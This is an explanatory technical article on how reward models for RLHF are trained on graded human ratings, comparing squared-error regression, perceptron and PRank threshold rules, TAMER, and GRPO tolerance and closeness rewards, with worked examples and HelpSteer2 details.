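# Loss functions and update rules for fitting reward models to graded human ratings

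## What graded ratings tell a reward model

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs by predicting how people would judge them. Developers use one because having people judge every answer a system produces during training would be too slow and expensive. They collect human judgements on a limited set of answers, fit the model to those judgements, and use its predictions from then on. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods companies use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

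Much of this feedback starts with a rater grading an answer, for example giving it a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Choosing the formula by which the reward model learns from that grade is hard because a grade holds less information than an ordinary number, and some uses of the reward model need the missing information.

In this invented example, a rater grades four responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?"

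| Response | Advice | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Soak it in hot bleach | 1 |
| B | Take it to a dry cleaner | 3 |
| C | Blot it, then rinse with cold water | 4 |
| D | The same as C, plus wool detergent and a warning to test a hidden patch first | 5 |

Real grades are noisier than this. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that NVIDIA built from 21,362 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.465 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters raised it to 0.706, and dropping the most disputed responses raised it to 0.791. The final dataset excludes about half of all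 the annotations. Its kappa for coherence, one of the other attributes, is still only 0.428.

Grades can come from chatbot users instead of paid raters. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in real conversations into explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Dropping messages without clear feedback left about 186,000 graded responses. Raters can also grade a comparison, marking one response as "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. Developers usually handle these labels with ad hoc adjustments, according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026).

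The grades are often discarded before training. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, reports that the most common practice is to keep only which of two responses did better and to train on that, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The four wine responses give six such pairs, and "D beats A" then looks the same as "D beats C", although the first pair is four grades apart and the second only one. Ties are dropped too. When Wang and colleagues turned their training set into pairs, they discarded every prompt whose two responses had equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,100 prompts.

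### How a network produces a score

The usual reward model is a pretrained language model with a new last step. The network reads the prompt and the response and computes, at the final token (the last fragment of text), a long list of numbers $h$ that encodes what it has read. A single linear layer turns this list into one number:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The score $s$ is the real number that the reward model computes before any squashing, clipping or rounding, so it can fall outside the range from 1 to 5. *CRISP* (2026), for example, adds a randomly initialised layer of this kind to each of two Qwen3 language models and trains the whole network along with the layer. Even a reward model trained only on pairs gives a score to any single response, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out, and developers use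 it that way after training.

Training needs a loss, a quantity $L$ that measures how badly the scores fit the human labels and that training reduces. The gradient is the list of slopes of $L$: for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. An update rule is the formula that changes the weights after an example, and the plainest one moves each weight a small step against its slope. For the linear layer, the chain rule of calculus gives

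$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \, h, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The factor $h$ stays the same under every loss. What changes from one loss to another is $\partial L / \partial s$, a single number for how hard, and in which direction, to push the score of this response. (A loss on a pair has one such term for each response.)

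Suppose response B has $h = (0.5, -1)$ and the layer has $w = (2, 0.4)$ and $b = 2$, which makes the score 2.6. The rater gave a 3, so the score should rise. If the loss has a slope of $-0.4$ with respect to the score and $\eta = 0.1$, the weights become $(2.02, 0.36)$, the constant becomes 2.04, and the new score is 2.69. The delta rule makes this adjustment proportional to the error, while the perceptron rule adjusts by a fixed amount and only when the predicted grade is wrong. Real training uses optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the steps, and it usually also updates the pretrained network by backpropagating the gradient through $h$.

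### Ordinal and interval scales

Using the 3 as a target for the score assumes something about the type of scale the grades form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes ordinal scales from interval scales. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order has meaning, so any relabelling that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts of the thing measured. The only relabellings that preserve this have the form $x' = ax + b$ with positive $a$, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

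A rating scale guarantees the order of the responses, such as C being better than B, but not the spacing between them. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. In the wine case, the gap between A and B (a ruined jumper against a trip to the cleaner) looks much more than twice as wide as the gap between C and D.

This matters whenever anyone averages the grades. An assistant that gives response A half the time and D half the time has a mean grade of 3, and so does one that always gives B. If the real worth of the grades 1, 3, 4 and 5 is 0, 6, 7 and 8, the first assistant averages 4 and the second 6. If it is 0, 1, 2 and 10, the first averages 5 and the second 1. Both sets of values preserve the rater's ordering, but a different assistant comes out ahead under each.

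Stevens concluded that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales, but he softened this because the forbidden arithmetic often gives useful results in practice. People have argued about it ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the way statisticians use his classification leaves the original criticisms of it unanswered and ignores decades of work in data analysis. By contrast, Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that no analysis that treats grades as plain numbers can reliably reveal when that treatment has gone wrong, and they recommend models that treat grades as ordered categories.

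A method can also assume equal steps between grades implicitly. The version of kappa in the HelpSteer2 work weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. This treats the scores as interval data, although HelpSteer2 describes them as ordinal. The assumption probably does little harm there. How unequal the steps are is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from scale to scale. Few people would defend equal steps for the WildReward grades, where the lowest step runs from rejecting an answer to correcting it and the highest from engaging with an answer to praising it.

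### Where a threshold or squashing function can sit

Grades come in steps between a lowest and a highest value, while the score can be any real number. To relate scores to grades, developers use thresholds (points on the score line that separate one grade from the next) and squashing functions, which map the score into a bounded range. The most common squashing function is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and 6 into 0.998. The sigmoid can go in three places, so engineers who talk about "putting a sigmoid on the reward" may mean different designs.

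The function can be part of the model's output. The WildReward model computes the probabilities that the grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and returns 1 plus their sum, so its reward always lies between 1 and 4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes further and makes the reward itself a discrete variable on an ordered scale. A function placed in the output affects both how the reward model trains and every reward it later produces.

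The sigmoid can be part of the loss without being part of the model. In the Bradley-Terry code that Lambert prints, the model returns the raw output of the linear layer for each response, and the loss applies the sigmoid to the difference between the two outputs. The loss isn't computed after training, so the score is unbounded. This approach also works for grades. *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of search results with relevance grades, describes a method that fits thresholds together with the score. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is 1.5, a result with a score of 2.5 has a probability of $\sigma(2.5 - 1.5) \approx 0.73$ of earning at least a 4. The method then ranks the results by score alone.

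Scores can also be transformed after the reward model is trained. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the score of a reference response from the reward model's score, then applies the logarithm of the sigmoid. This changes the rewards given to the system that trains on them, but not the reward model's weights. Rounding a score to the nearest grade or clipping it at a maximum has the same effect.

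Whether an objection to a function holds can depend on where the function is applied. A sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero, so using one in a reward model's output can stall the model's training. Applying the sigmoid after training cannot affect the reward model, though it can stall the system that learns from the model. Similarly, an assumption about the spacing between grades can be absent from the loss but present in the final score. Peng and colleagues chose a loss that does not treat the intervals between grades as uniform, but their final score adds three probabilities with equal weight, which makes every step worth one point again. Yan and colleagues use a score of the same form and state that it assumes evenly spaced grades.

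### Which uses need more than the order

Whether any of this does damage depends on what happens to the scores. The simplest use is best-of-n: draw $n$ responses from the system and return the one with the highest score, choosing at random among ties, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines it. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the chance that a response $y$ wins, when no other response has the same score, as

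$$(P_{<y} + p(y))^n - (P_{<y})^n$$

where $p(y)$ is the chance of drawing $y$ and $P_{<y}$ the chance of drawing something with a lower score. The scores themselves do not appear. If the system produces A, B, C and D equally often and $n = 4$, D wins 68% of the time, C 25%, B 6% and A 0.4%, whether the scores are 1, 3, 4 and 5 or 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. Stretching or squashing changes nothing as long as it keeps the order strict. Clipping at 4 does not keep it strict: C and D now tie, and D's share falls from 68% to 47%.

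What data filtering requires of the scores depends on the filter. Keeping the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for one of the HelpSteer2 training runs, requires only the order within the prompt. A fixed cut-off such as "drop everything below a 3" requires a score to stand for the same quality on every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot ensure this, because adding 10 to every score for only the wine question would leave every preference the model predicts unchanged. The HelpSteer2 paper gives this as a reason to fit the ratings directly, since scores in rating units can be compared across prompts.

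Policy optimisation, which means training the AI system itself to obtain high reward, makes the heaviest demands. (The "policy" is the system under training.) Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the ideal result of such training has a known form, on which Wang and colleagues build their log-sigmoid transformation:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\gamma}$$

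Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$ and rewards of 4 for C and 5 for D, training multiplies the odds of D over C by $e$, about 2.7. Raising D's reward to 7 increases the factor to about 20, though the order of the responses is the same. Unlimited training without the penalty, which nobody does in practice, would put all the probability on D however far apart the rewards were.

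Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a more general version for systems that take sequences of actions. Knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to find the best behaviour when chance affects what happens. Preferences between gambles, such as the choice between an even chance of A or D and a guaranteed B, would determine the outcomes' values except for the unit and the zero point, giving an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

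The distances between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. Suppose one reward model scores the four wine responses 1, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. Both rank all six pairs correctly, but if the responses are equally likely, the variance of the reward is about 2.19 under the first model and 0.0125 under the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power $-1/3$, so a policy can still learn extremely slowly from a reward model that ranks perfectly. Dividing all rewards by a single standard deviation, a common step, fixes the problem when scores are equally compressed on every prompt, but not when they are close together on one prompt and spread out on another.

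A developer has to decide how much to infer from graded ratings. Treating 1, 3, 4 and 5 as measurements gives the simplest loss and a score in rating units, but it fixes the distances between grades in advance. Treating them as ordered categories means the thresholds between grades are estimated from the data, but this requires an assumption about how raters err. Using only comparisons gives up the common level across prompts. The developer can choose among these approaches mostly on accuracy and convenience if the scores will only be used to pick the best of several answers, but if a policy will be trained on the scores, the developer is also choosing how much better a 5 is than a 4.

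## Correcting by the size of the error or only at a threshold

The simplest way to treat a grade as a measurement is to subtract the score from it and correct in proportion to the difference. Squared error leads to this rule:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - s)^2$$

Here $y$ is the grade and $s$ the score, and the ½ only cancels a 2 in the next step. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is $s - y$, so the update for the linear layer becomes

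$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - s)\,h, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y - s)$$

This is the delta rule. The earlier update on Response B in the wine example followed it, since the slope of $-0.4$ was the score of 2.6 minus the grade of 3.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff developed the rule at Stanford in 1960 for ADALINE, a device that used adjustable resistors as weights. ADALINE added up its weighted inputs and then applied a threshold, which turned the sum into one of two answers. Training compared the target with the sum, before the threshold. The perceptron, a slightly older learning machine of similar design, compares the target with the answer that comes out after the threshold. That answer can only be right or wrong, so every correction has the same strength:

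$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, t\, h \ \text{ if the answer is wrong}, \qquad w \leftarrow w \ \text{ if it is right}$$

where $t$ is $+1$ if the score should have been above the threshold and $-1$ if it should have been below. Gradient descent on the thresholded answer itself would go nowhere, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope at all. But the perceptron rule does follow the gradient of another loss, $\max(0, -t(s - \theta))$, the distance by which the score lies on the wrong side of the threshold $\theta$. (Ordinal regression uses smooth relatives of this loss.)

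To compare the two rules, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the model has a single input that always equals 1 and no constant term, so the score equals the weight. The threshold rule here uses only whether the grade is above 3.

| Score | Grade | Change under the delta rule | Change under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | +0.15 | +0.1 |
| 2.5 | 5 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| 3.1 | 5 | +0.19 | 0 |
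| 2.5 | 1 | −0.15 | 0 |

The difference grows when the same example is repeated. Starting from 2.5, the threshold rule takes six steps and stops at 3.1, whether the grade is 4 or 5. The delta rule removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step, so with a grade of 5 the score is 3.67 after six steps and 4.70 after twenty. The threshold rule's scores can't be used to pick a 5 over a 4, because its input doesn't distinguish the two grades.

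### What each rule guarantees

Some datasets are separable, meaning that at least one setting of the weights puts every example on the right side of the threshold. On such data the perceptron rule makes only a limited number of mistakes, however long training goes on. In 2001 Crammer and Singer, in *Pranking with Ranking*, proved a bound for any number of grades, and with two grades it applies to the perceptron with a learned threshold. Let $R$ be the length of the longest input $h$. Take a perfect rule, scale it so that its weights and threshold together form a vector of length 1, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest distance by which it clears the threshold on any example. Then

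$$\text{number of mistakes} \le \frac{R^2 + 1}{\gamma^2}$$

If no input is longer than 3 and the perfect rule clears the threshold by at least 0.5, the perceptron makes at most 40 mistakes, however large the dataset is.

The proof bounds the length of the current rule from below and above. The weights and threshold start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. Every correction raises the overlap (the dot product) between the current rule and the perfect one by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes the current rule has a length of at least $\gamma M$. Corrections happen only when the score is on the wrong side, so each one adds at most $R^2 + 1$ to the squared length. Together these give $\gamma^2 M^2 \le (R^2 + 1)M$, and dividing by $\gamma^2 M$ gives the bound $M \le (R^2 + 1)/\gamma^2$.

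Human grades tend to break the assumption. If one rater gives a response a 2 and another gives the same response a 4, no weights can put its score both below and above 3, so the perceptron rule never stops correcting. Suppose four raters repeatedly grade one response 5, 5, 5 and 1. In the example with a single input, the threshold rule ends up moving the score between 3.0 and 3.1 forever, because each 1 pushes it down and the next 5 pushes it back. The delta rule also keeps moving the score, but between about 3.84 and 4.15, around the mean grade of 4. For the threshold rule, the size of the movement is a less serious problem here than its location. The score stays near the threshold, so three raters out of four giving a 5 have no more effect on it than two would.

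The delta rule has its own condition, which concerns the step size. With an input of 1, each update multiplies the error by $1 - \eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the error shrinks by a tenth, at $\eta = 1$ it disappears in one step, and at $\eta = 2.5$ it flips sign and grows by half every time. In general the weights converge on average if

$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between inputs, in other words the mean squared input along the direction in which the inputs are strongest. A more cautious limit replaces $\lambda_{\max}$ with the mean squared length of the whole input, and practitioners stay well under even that. The limit can be tight for a language model. If $h$ has 4,096 entries of size about 1, its squared length is about 4,096 and $\eta$ has to stay below roughly 0.0005.

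Within that limit, the delta rule approaches the least-squares solution, the weights with the smallest mean squared error over the data, even when no weights fit the data perfectly. The weights keep fluctuating near this solution if the step size is constant, but converge to it if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. For a single response, if the step size is $1/n$ at the $n$-th rating, the score after each update is exactly the average of the ratings so far.

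### Too high on the correct side

A model that approaches the least-squares solution can still put responses on the wrong side of a threshold, even when another rule would place them all correctly. Suppose the only input is the number of correct cleaning steps in an answer. A rater gives a 2 to two answers, with 0 and 1 steps, and a 4 to three answers, with 2, 3 and 20 steps. The score $s = 2x$, where $x$ is the number of steps, puts all five answers on the correct side of 3. But it gives the longest answer a 40 where the rater gave a 4, a squared error of 1,296. The least-squares line avoids such a large error by being nearly flat, at about $s = 2.85 + 0.067x$. It gives the answer with two steps a 2.98, which is on the wrong side of 3. A perceptron with a learned threshold would eventually get all five right.

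The main objection to the delta rule is that it corrects a score for being too high even when the score is on the correct side. How much this matters depends on the grade. If a response has a grade of 4 and a score of 5.8, the score is wrong, since the rater could have given a 5 and didn't. If the grade is 5, the rater could not have gone higher, so the 5 can mean "exactly this good" or "at least this good". Under the second reading, there is no reason to lower the 5.8 by 0.08. The same holds at the bottom of the scale for a response that is much worse than the usual 1.

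The pull does have the advantage of keeping the score in rating units, whereas the perceptron's score has no natural unit. If the perceptron's weights and threshold both start at zero, doubling the learning rate doubles every score and leaves every prediction the same.

### PRank and several thresholds

A single threshold throws away most of a five-point scale, but nothing limits the method to one. Crammer and Singer's algorithm, PRank (short for perceptron ranking), keeps one list of weights and, for $k$ grades, $k - 1$ thresholds $\theta_1 \le \theta_2 \le \dots \le \theta_{k-1}$, and it learns all of them together. Everything starts at zero. For each rated example the algorithm does the following:

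1. It computes the score $s = w \cdot h$ and predicts the lowest grade $r$ with $s < \theta_r$, or the top grade if no threshold lies above the score.
2. If the prediction matches the true grade, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it checks each threshold. The score should be above every threshold below the true grade's interval and below all the others. For a threshold on the wrong side it sets $\tau_r = +1$ if the score should have been above it and $\tau_r = -1$ if the score should have been below. For the rest, $\tau_r = 0$.
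4. It moves the score and the offending thresholds towards each other:

$$w \leftarrow w + \Big(\sum_r \tau_r\Big) h, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \tau_r$$

In an invented example with five grades, an input of 0.5 has a true grade of 4, so its score belongs between the third and fourth thresholds.

| | Weight | Score | Thresholds | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | −1 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1 |
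| After one update | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1, 0, 0, 3 | 2 |
| After two updates | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 4 |

In the first update, three thresholds are on the wrong side, so the weight rises by three times the input and each of the three thresholds drops by 1. In the second update, two thresholds are on the wrong side. The first three thresholds are now equal, so the model cannot predict grades 2 or 3 until examples with those grades separate the thresholds again. Crammer and Singer prove that thresholds can meet but never cross. The proof relies on thresholds starting equal and moving by whole units, and on equal thresholds either moving together or separating in the right direction.

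PRank avoids both problems with the simpler rules. It corrects in proportion to the error, so a prediction three grades off moves the weights three times as far as a prediction one grade off. It measures the error in grades, so the developer doesn't have to specify how far apart the grades are on the score line. A response with a grade of 5 is never corrected for scoring too high, because there is no threshold above that grade.

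The guarantee also extends to PRank. If some rule grades every example correctly, PRank's errors, counted in grades, total at most $(k-1)(R^2+1)/\gamma^2$. With five grades and the numbers used earlier, the bound is 160.

Crammer and Singer compared PRank with the Widrow-Hoff rule, whose scores they rounded to the nearest grade, and with a perceptron that had separate weights for each grade. In the first test, they generated 100 sequences of 7,000 random points and gave each point one of five grades using a formula with some noise. Widrow-Hoff had the lowest error at first, but PRank's was lower after about 500 points, and PRank finished with far fewer mistakes. The perceptron did worst. The second test used EachMovie, a dataset of film ratings with six grades. The algorithms predicted one viewer's ratings from those of thousands of others, and the test was repeated for 500 randomly chosen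 viewers. PRank had a lower error than Widrow-Hoff throughout.

The first test favoured PRank somewhat. The formula's thresholds were at −1, −0.1, 0.25 and 1, so the middle grades covered unequal stretches of the line, while Widrow-Hoff treated the grades as equally spaced. The test also used PRank's own measure of success, the distance in grades between prediction and truth. Still, unequal spacing is reasonable to expect in human ratings, and PRank also did better on those. The film data had more fellow viewers to use as inputs than films to predict, so a perfect rule probably existed for most viewers. The same would be true of a reward model with thousands of entries in $h$ and only a few hundred ratings, but not of one with a hundred thousand noisy ratings.

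### TAMER and live feedback

The delta rule has also been used to learn from human feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER, a method in which a person trains a game-playing program by watching it and pressing one key for approval or another for disapproval. The program fits a model of the trainer's feedback, in effect a small reward model, and takes whichever action the model predicts the trainer will like most.

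Their algorithm uses the unmodified delta rule. The error is the trainer's feedback minus the model's linear prediction, and each weight changes by the step size times the error times the input. The program makes no update when the feedback is zero, because silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention. An earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), calls the same linear model "a perceptron". The correction in that paper is also proportional to the real-valued error, although the name can easily suggest the perceptron rule.

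Nine people trained programs to play Tetris by pressing keys for a few minutes. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. A method that learned from the game's points had reached 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually did much better. One reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, but it had learned nothing in the first 500.

Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same move earns less approval later. The delta rule suits this situation because, with a constant step, it keeps following recent feedback instead of settling. They also point out that with so few examples and a small step, the predictions never reach the true feedback values, but this does no harm as long as the best action has the highest prediction.

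The objection about scores on the correct side applies here, with the odd result that praising a move can lower its predicted rating. This happens if one press of the approval key counts as 1 and the model predicts 1.3. With greedy choice between actions, this will rarely change which action the program picks, and there was no sign of it in the experiments. They show that the delta rule was good enough for this task, but they did not include a version of TAMER with the perceptron rule, so it is unknown whether a threshold rule would have been worse.

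### Grades written as text

In many recent evaluators, a language model evaluates a response or image by writing out some reasoning and then a grade such as "3.8", rather than producing the score with a linear layer. The gradient of the error can't pass back through a written number, so developers train these models by reinforcement learning, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each item, the model writes several answers, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. The reward formula therefore determines whether the correction depends on the size of the error or only on whether the error crosses a threshold.

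*Q-Insight* (2025), a model that rates image quality, uses a tolerance: an answer earns the reward only if the written score is within a set distance of the human one. Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, reward closeness instead. Their evaluator grades images that other models generate from text, and its reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\,\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the written score and $y$ the human one. A perfect answer gets 1 and the worst possible answer gets −1.

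The tolerance and the closeness formula give different results when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose the human score is 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, the tolerance is 0.35, and the model answers 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.5. Under the tolerance, all six answers get zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the item. Under the closeness formula, they get 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and training shifts the model towards the higher scores. The tolerance also produces no update when all the answers are close enough, and in that respect it behaves like the perceptron.

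The delta rule's corrections shrink with the error, but those from a closeness reward under GRPO do not, because GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If the model writes 2 and 4 for an item with a human score of 4, the two answers get advantages of −1 and +1. If it writes 3.9 and 4.0, they get the same advantages. A closeness reward may therefore train the model just as strongly on differences that are smaller than the noise in the human scores. A tolerance avoids this by giving the same reward to all answers close enough to the human score.

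Ma and colleagues trained the evaluator once with the closeness reward and once with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with human judgements (multiplied by 100) for written scores, and the percentage of correct choices for an evaluator that picks the better of two images.

| Test | Closeness reward | Right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
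| Overall quality, T2I-Eval | 58.74 | 47.25 |
| Faithfulness to the text, TIFA | 69.03 | 61.03 |
| Choosing between two images, ImageReward | 66.07 | 65.19 |

The gap is large for written scores and small for choices between images. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because a choice has only three possible answers (either image or a tie), while a score can miss by a little or a lot. Elsewhere, the paper reports the first row's 58.74 for a version with extra training and gives 58.13 for the plain version. Even with the lower figure, the gap is almost 11 points.

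On a scale from 0 to 10, a reward for being correct is a very narrow tolerance, and a model will often write a whole group of answers without any falling within it, so this result doesn't show that tolerances in general work badly. *Q-Insight* reports results for tolerances of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 on seven image datasets. Averaged over the datasets, one of its two correlation measures ranges from 0.796 to 0.807 and the other from 0.770 to 0.786, with 0.25 best on both. The narrowest tolerance does worse than 0.25, but by much less than 11 points.

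Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, also found a small gap when rewarding a model for ordering pairs of images correctly. They compared an all-or-nothing reward with a continuous one that rises with the probability the model's scores give to the correct order. Averaged over eight datasets, the rank correlation was 0.772 with the all-or-nothing reward and 0.777 with the continuous one, though the all-or-nothing reward did better on two of the eight. *Q-Insight*, which applies a tolerance to the score itself, got 0.766. These differences are small enough that the choice of training images could plausibly matter more. The test is also narrower than the one by Ma and colleagues, because both rewards use only the order of the human scores, not the distance between them.

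A developer can combine the two ideas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment*, pay nothing outside a tolerance $t$ and pay for closeness inside it:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\pi x / t)\big) \ \text{ if } x < t, \qquad r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the human score. An exact answer earns 1 and an answer halfway to the limit earns 0.5. Their model reached an average rank correlation of 0.832 on six datasets against 0.789 for *Q-Insight*, after training on the same collection of photographs. They also rewarded the model for matching human explanations and for rating an image from its own description, so how much of the gain comes from the cosine is anyone's guess. And a group of answers that all fall outside $t$ still teaches the model nothing.

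When raters disagree, the best answer also depends on the formula. Suppose five people rate a response 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and training uses each rating as a separate target. A model that maximised its average reward under a tolerance of 0.35 would write 5, the most common grade. Under the closeness formula it would write 4, the median. The delta rule would bring a real-valued score to 3.4, the mean. None of these is obviously the correct summary. In most image-quality datasets the ratings are already averaged, so the target is 3.4 whichever formula the developer picks.

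Tolerance and closeness share one weakness, which is that both depend on the absolute level of the scores. If people rate three images 2, 3 and 4 and the model writes 3, 4 and 5, the order and the spacing are perfect and every answer is off by 1. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, separate this kind of error from the rest. For $N$ images with errors $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ and a mean error $\bar{e}$,

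$$\sum_i e_i^2 = \sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})^2 + N\bar{e}^2$$

The first term measures errors in the gaps between images, and the second measures a shift of the whole scale. In the example, all the error is in the second term. Such shifts are common when training data comes from several sources. Wu and colleagues added a dataset rated from 0 to 100 to one rated from 1 to 5, and rescaled the ratings so that *Q-Insight* could use a single tolerance for both. *Q-Insight*'s average rank correlation fell from 0.766 to 0.759 despite the extra data, while the average for their own model, which learns only from order within each dataset, rose from 0.777 to 0.791.

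## Fitting a real-valued score by squared error

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself, using a linear output and squared error, the loss behind the delta rule. NVIDIA's HelpSteer models are a well-documented example. Building one takes four steps:

1. Prepare the targets. Each response in HelpSteer2 has a rating from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
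2. Attach a linear layer to a pretrained language model. Wang and colleagues used a layer with five outputs, one per attribute, on Llama 3 70B and on an in-house model with 340 billion parameters.
3. Minimise the mean squared error between outputs and targets. They went through the data twice in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.000002 for the smaller model, and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.
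4. Read each output as a predicted rating. A helpfulness output of 3.4 is a prediction that people would rate the response 3.4 on average.

Squared error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27, so a model that gave every response the average rating would have a squared error of about 1.61. For coherence, where most responses score near the top, always predicting the average would give an error of only 0.42. An error of 0.5 is therefore a good result for helpfulness, but for coherence it is worse than predicting the average.

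Policy optimisation needs one number instead of five, so Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, then subtracted the mean over the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so about three quarters of the weight goes to two ratings that measure nearly the same thing. Verbosity gets no weight, but Wang and colleagues argue that giving it a separate output helps the model distinguish length from quality, which models trained on pairs can confuse. That is plausible, but verbosity's correlation with helpfulness in this dataset is only 0.06, so there was little risk of confusing the two. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead uses the separate ratings to define many mixes of attributes and test how well a model can follow each one.

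### The score is a mean

Suppose many people rate the same response $x$. For any score $s$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]-s\big)^2$$

The first part is the disagreement among raters, which does not depend on $s$. The second part is zero when $s$ equals the mean rating and positive otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore brings the score to the mean rating given the input, whatever the distribution of the ratings. When each response has only one rating, the network has to estimate this mean from the ratings of similar responses.

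If half the raters give a response a 1 and half give it a 5, the score that minimises squared error is 3, a grade that nobody gave. The mean squared error at that score is 4. A response that everyone rates 3 gets the same score with no error. Best-of-n and policy optimisation will treat the two responses as equally good.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the raters disagree. If half of them like jokes in an answer and half don't, 3 is a fair summary of how satisfied users will be on average. If half of them noticed that the advice would ruin the jumper and the others didn't, the answer deserves a 1, and the score is 2 points too high.

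A developer cannot recover the raters' disagreement from the score without assuming something about it. SteerLM 2.0, one of Wang and colleagues' methods for training the policy, needs the probability of each rating. They obtain it by dividing the score by 4 to get a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and assuming a Beta distribution (a flexible curve on that range) with parameters $24r$ and $24 - 24r$. For a score of 2, this gives a standard deviation of 0.4 in rating units, so nearly all the probability lies close to 2 even if the raters were split between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues chose 24 to match their training data, from which they had removed the most disputed responses.

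### Averaging, dropping and centring

A developer controls a regression reward model mostly through the choice of target. The default target is the average of the raters' ratings. Training separately on each of a response's $m$ ratings is the same as training on their average with a weight of $m$, because the model's score doesn't affect the part of the squared error that comes from disagreement among raters. Training on averages gives a different result only when some responses have more ratings than others and the developer weights every average equally. Averaging also reduces noise. If individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of three independent ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

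Dropping outlying ratings changes the target more. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three most in agreement. If five raters give 4, 3, 0, 4 and 1, the three closest ratings are 4, 4 and 3. The model is therefore fitted to 3.67, the mean of those three, instead of 2.4, the mean of all five. This filtering also accounts for part of the rise in HelpSteer2's agreement figures, because removing disagreements raises any measure of agreement.

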